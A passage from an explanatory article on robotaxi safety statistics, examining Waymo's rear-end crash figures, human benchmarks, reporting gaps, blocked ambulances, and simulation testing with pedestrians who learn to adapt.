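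*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing how often driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often they are hit from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time one hit them, compared with 1 for human drivers. Without Waymo the ratio is 0.14, with a range from 0 to 0.45 because few crashes remain. Teoh's rates imply 0.15. Driverless cars evidently seldom run into the car ahead, but the ratio would also be low if other people hit them unusually often, and Jang notes that abrupt braking would have this effect.

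### Do other drivers hit Waymos less often?

The 40% reduction matters most for adaptation because it depends on the drivers behind the car, but it is also the least certain figure. It is based on 13 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 65% fewer crashes to 3% more.

Waymo's own figures cover far more miles. Through March 2026, over 220.6 million driverless miles, Waymo counted 73 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, where it would expect 139 from human drivers. By the end of June the distance was 271.3 million miles, and Waymo reported these results:

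| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up a sixth of the crashes Waymo would expect from human drivers, but nearly half of those its cars actually have. The company doesn't separate the crashes in which its car hit the other vehicle, but their effect can be roughly estimated. Suppose human drivers would have two front-to-rear crashes, one as the striking car and one as the car struck. A 48% reduction leaves 1.04. If Waymos run into others 91% less often, they are the striking car in 0.09 of those crashes and the car struck in the other 0.95. On these numbers, other drivers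 run into Waymos almost as often as they run into one another, not 40% less often.

The calculation mixes two sources that cover different years and use different thresholds for what counts as a crash. Given the uncertainty in the 91%, Waymo's cars could be hit from behind anywhere from a third less often to 2% more often than usual. For crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo's reduction in front-to-rear crashes is 41%, and the same calculation gives about 10% more hits from behind. The figures suggest that Waymo's cars hardly ever run into the car ahead, but nobody has yet shown that people behind them crash less than usual. There is also no sign of the fivefold excess that Goodall found in the test cars.

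If robotaxis' odd stops were the main cause, many of these crashes should follow a stop that a person wouldn't have made. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 while it stood at a stop sign or red light
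- 13 while it was moving
- six while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle
- four after it stopped for a passenger
- one when a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic

Half of the crashes happened at places where any driver should expect a car to stop, so ordinary inattention probably explains most of those. Drivers were most likely to have been surprised in the ten crashes that came after a car yielded or stopped for a passenger, and in some of the 13. In one rear-end crash, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, landed in the path of another car and was killed.

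### Comparing like with like

The choice of human benchmark can affect a safety comparison as much as the driving does. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's figure is higher mainly because it gives more weight to the crowded districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh's covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, where the cars didn't go. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.31 in Teoh's data and 0.67 in Waymo's, which uses a broader count of injuries and covers more years. Waymo's cars therefore had 76% fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark in Teoh's comparison and 90% fewer in Waymo's. Both reductions are large, but neither estimate is precise enough to quote to the nearest percentage point.

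Adjusting for unreported crashes matters more where Waymo's safety gains are smaller. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so it raises its crash count for human drivers by almost half. Without that adjustment, the 169 front-to-rear crashes expected of human drivers become about 115, and the estimated reduction falls from 48% to 23%. Some adjustment is surely right, since people settle minor crashes privately. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the figure may vary by city.

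Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in Teoh's sample were empty. Nobody can get hurt in an empty car, and Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between AVs and human drivers in how often a crash injures somebody. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, though, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

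Teoh and colleagues add that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or on their phones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars changed the result only slightly. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all drivers and 90% lower than those for people driving recent models with driver assistance.

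### Who writes the reports

The companies do, and their accounts of crashes lean their way, perhaps without anyone intending it. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had done the hitting, and told it to go by the points of contact and ignore blame. The reports also record the damaged areas in a separate field, and by that field the AV had done the hitting in 26 cases. The model, reading only the prose, recognised seven. (Jang's main result uses the damage field.)

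Towing usually means that a crash was serious, but a fleet may tow a car because a knock has put a sensor out of line. In Jang's full set of reports, only the AV was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, although the AV was usually the one standing still. Counting any tow as a sign of severity makes AVs look ten times as prone as human drivers to serious reversing crashes, but counting only tows of the other vehicle leaves no such crashes in the sample.

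Other companies provide less crash data than Waymo. Tesla redacts almost all the important details of its crashes, including the narrative, according to Understanding AI. China has large robotaxi fleets but publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, says that censors take down public posts about AV crashes. Nearly all of the evidence therefore comes from Waymo's fleet. Waymo accounts for 455 of the 456 crashes that Jang found for 2021 to 2024 under the most obvious federal code for a car with nobody at the wheel, because Cruise filled in the same field differently.

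In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says the data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh's team wants the government to require mileage reports by month and place.

### Crashes the robotaxi isn't in

On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It wasn't cleared for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came down the ramp and steered round it. The fifth, a Honda SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane while steering round the Waymo. The pickup went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.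 Two people in it complained of back pain.

Waymo reported the crash even though nothing touched its car, so Understanding AI could describe it. But the company's published comparison with human drivers leaves out every crash in which nobody hit its car. Waymo's reason is reasonable: police databases don't list vehicles that nobody hit, so counting such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair. But if robotaxis cause more of these crashes than human drivers do, for example by stopping where others must swerve, leaving them out favours the robotaxis. Adaptation could also do the most unseen harm in these crashes, because a driver who cuts in front of an AV or swerves round it can hit a third vehicle while the AV brakes in time.

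Citywide crash totals can't yet show whether robotaxis cause extra crashes among other vehicles. In 2024 Waymo drove 13.5 million miles in the San Francisco area, while everybody else drove about 10.5 billion. People driving as far as Waymo did would have been in about 27 police-reported crashes. If the robotaxis had caused 27 extra crashes among other vehicles, their whole safety advantage would have disappeared, but the increase would have been too small to detect. The area's human drivers were in about 21,000 crashes that year, and chance alone moves a number of that size by 150 or so. To detect such an effect, researchers would have to compare crashes on particular streets, before and after robotaxis became common there, with crashes on similar streets that had none.

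Crash records leave out near misses. A pedestrian who jumps back, or a driver who stops with a foot to spare, leaves no public record, though the car's sensors have probably captured both. Records of minor contact are disappearing too, because since June 2025 the federal rules have set a damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Researchers no longer have to sift through hundreds of reports of scraped bumpers, but they also lose the minor incidents in which a change in people's behaviour might show up first.

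### Blocked ambulances

A stopped robotaxi can do harm without a collision. During a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), which notes that such delays rarely appear in federal data. Crash statistics would not have counted a death caused by this delay.

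Drivers usually make way for an ambulance by pulling over, backing up or mounting the kerb, and crews rely on this. An automated car that stops when its software can't interpret a situation doesn't make way, and a whole fleet running the same software can stop at once. In early April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go shut down and stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Understanding AI describes the event, but there is no official count of the crashes or of the ambulances and fire engines that had to take another route.

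Emergency services could record delays caused by driverless vehicles without help from the companies. Dispatch centres already log when a crew sets out and arrives, and crews could add a note whenever a driverless vehicle held them up. They would also need to note delays caused by human drivers, for comparison, since human drivers block ambulances too.

### A record that is always a little out of date

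Every crash rate reflects how people behaved around the fleet during the period it covers. Waymo has driven more than four-fifths of its 271 million miles since Teoh's study period. In that time it has made its cars more assertive and begun service in new cities. According to Hubbard, it completed a record 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, so it wouldn't have shown the freeway problems that led California to bar the cars from freeways in November.

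If people become bolder around robotaxis, front-to-rear crashes per mile should eventually rise, as drivers cut in front of the robotaxis and the drivers behind fail to stop when they brake. No such rise has appeared so far. Waymo's two reports imply 0.33 front-to-rear injury crashes per million miles through March 2026 and about 0.30 in the three months after, but the second figure comes from only 15 crashes, too few to rule out a 25% increase. An earlier version of the company's analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and doesn't list front-to-rear crashes among the types that had fallen significantly, whereas the latest figures do. The cars may have improved, or the extra miles may have made the difference detectable.

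The low share of robotaxis in traffic also limits what crash records can show about how people learn to behave around them. A commuter who meets one Waymo a week has little reason to develop new habits. If those habits form only when every fifth car is a robotaxi, today's crash rates don't yet reflect them.

### Testing against people who react

Companies can't wait for crash records before judging whether new driving software is safe, so they test it in simulation first. The simplest way is to replay a recorded encounter with the new software controlling the car. Everyone else does exactly what they did in the recording. A pedestrian who waited because the original car didn't slow will wait again, even if the new software slows enough that a real person would have stepped out.

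In more elaborate simulations, the other drivers react, but their habits are fixed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test in which simulated drivers make human errors with set probabilities. The researchers adjust those probabilities until the simulated crashes occur in the same proportions as real ones, assuming that doubling the rate of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This makes rare dangers common enough to study. But the real crashes happened in traffic made up of human drivers. The simulated drivers keep making the same errors at the same rate however the AV behaves, and never learn to take advantage of it.

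That omission can reverse a result. The number of pedestrians a car hits is the number who step out in front of it times the chance that it fails to stop. Suppose an update halves that chance, and people notice and step out three times as often. The test promises half as many collisions, and the street has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as many. (Tripling is an invented figure, but Reddy's simulations of side-road queues went wrong in the same way when they left adaptation out.)

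Wang's (2026) doctoral thesis at Leeds, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulates pedestrians who learn by trial and error. They see a car's speed and distance imprecisely, as people do, and walking takes effort. Each learns the best strategy these limits allow. Their crossing decisions depend on the car's speed and time of arrival much as real pedestrians' do. In another version the cars learn too, and both cars and pedestrians learn to yield and adjust their speed in ways close to those in recordings of real traffic.

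Wang also tested a full set of AV control software with the learning pedestrian instead of the rule-following one that comes with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The learning pedestrian accepted more realistic gaps, and the car slowed more smoothly. The pedestrian could also produce *adversarial* encounters, chosen to be hard for the car, and tuning the car's braking on these made crossings safer and quicker.

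To look for adaptation, engineers could train a simulated pedestrian afresh against each new version of the software. If the new pedestrian accepts shorter gaps than the old one, that would warn them before release that people may learn to do the same. It wouldn't show how quickly people would learn, and it would cover only people who want to cross the road, not those who might throw eggs at the car. Adversarial tests cover some of these other behaviours, since they search for what the car handles worst, but they can't show how many real people would behave that way.

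### Other fleets and other machines

Waymo's safety record doesn't carry over to other AVs. In Goodall's data, other drivers ran into Cruise's cars four times as often as into Waymo's, though the two companies drove on different streets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software for driverless cars, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. No taxi service runs on software with those results, but the claim that automated vehicles are safer than people applies only to Waymo's cars.

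The same fleet in a new city is an easier case, though early numbers can mislead. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a Waymo crash rate 3% above the human one, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. Insurers handle small samples with *credibility weighting*, which blends a city's own rate with the fleet's rate elsewhere and gives the city more weight as its miles add up. Giving Austin's early rate of 3.6 crashes per million miles a weight of one tenth, and Waymo's overall rate of 1.28 the rest, would have produced an estimate of about 1.5. That is a more sensible guess than either 3.6 or assuming there was no problem. The method assumes that people in the new city will come to treat the cars much as people elsewhere do. The difference between American and Japanese players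 in the trust games raises some doubt about whether that would hold in Tokyo.

These percentages don't apply to delivery robots or warehouse arms. A robot's risk depends on how often people come near it, and miles don't measure that. A slow robot that stops for everyone may well be the one that gets hit in most of its collisions, as robotaxis are, but that share would be no more informative than Goodall's 73%. The same method still works for robots if collisions are divided by a suitable measure of exposure and the rate is compared with that of people who did the same job before.

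Software agents, like cars, need a safety measure that counts harm beyond their own errors. Reporting only an agent's own error rate is like counting only the crashes that were the car's fault. In the experiment with Marvin, the harm done by an update showed up only in the joint score of person and agent. In markets with trading robots, people who lose money in a sudden crash may never have dealt with a robot, much like the two people in the pickup on US 101.
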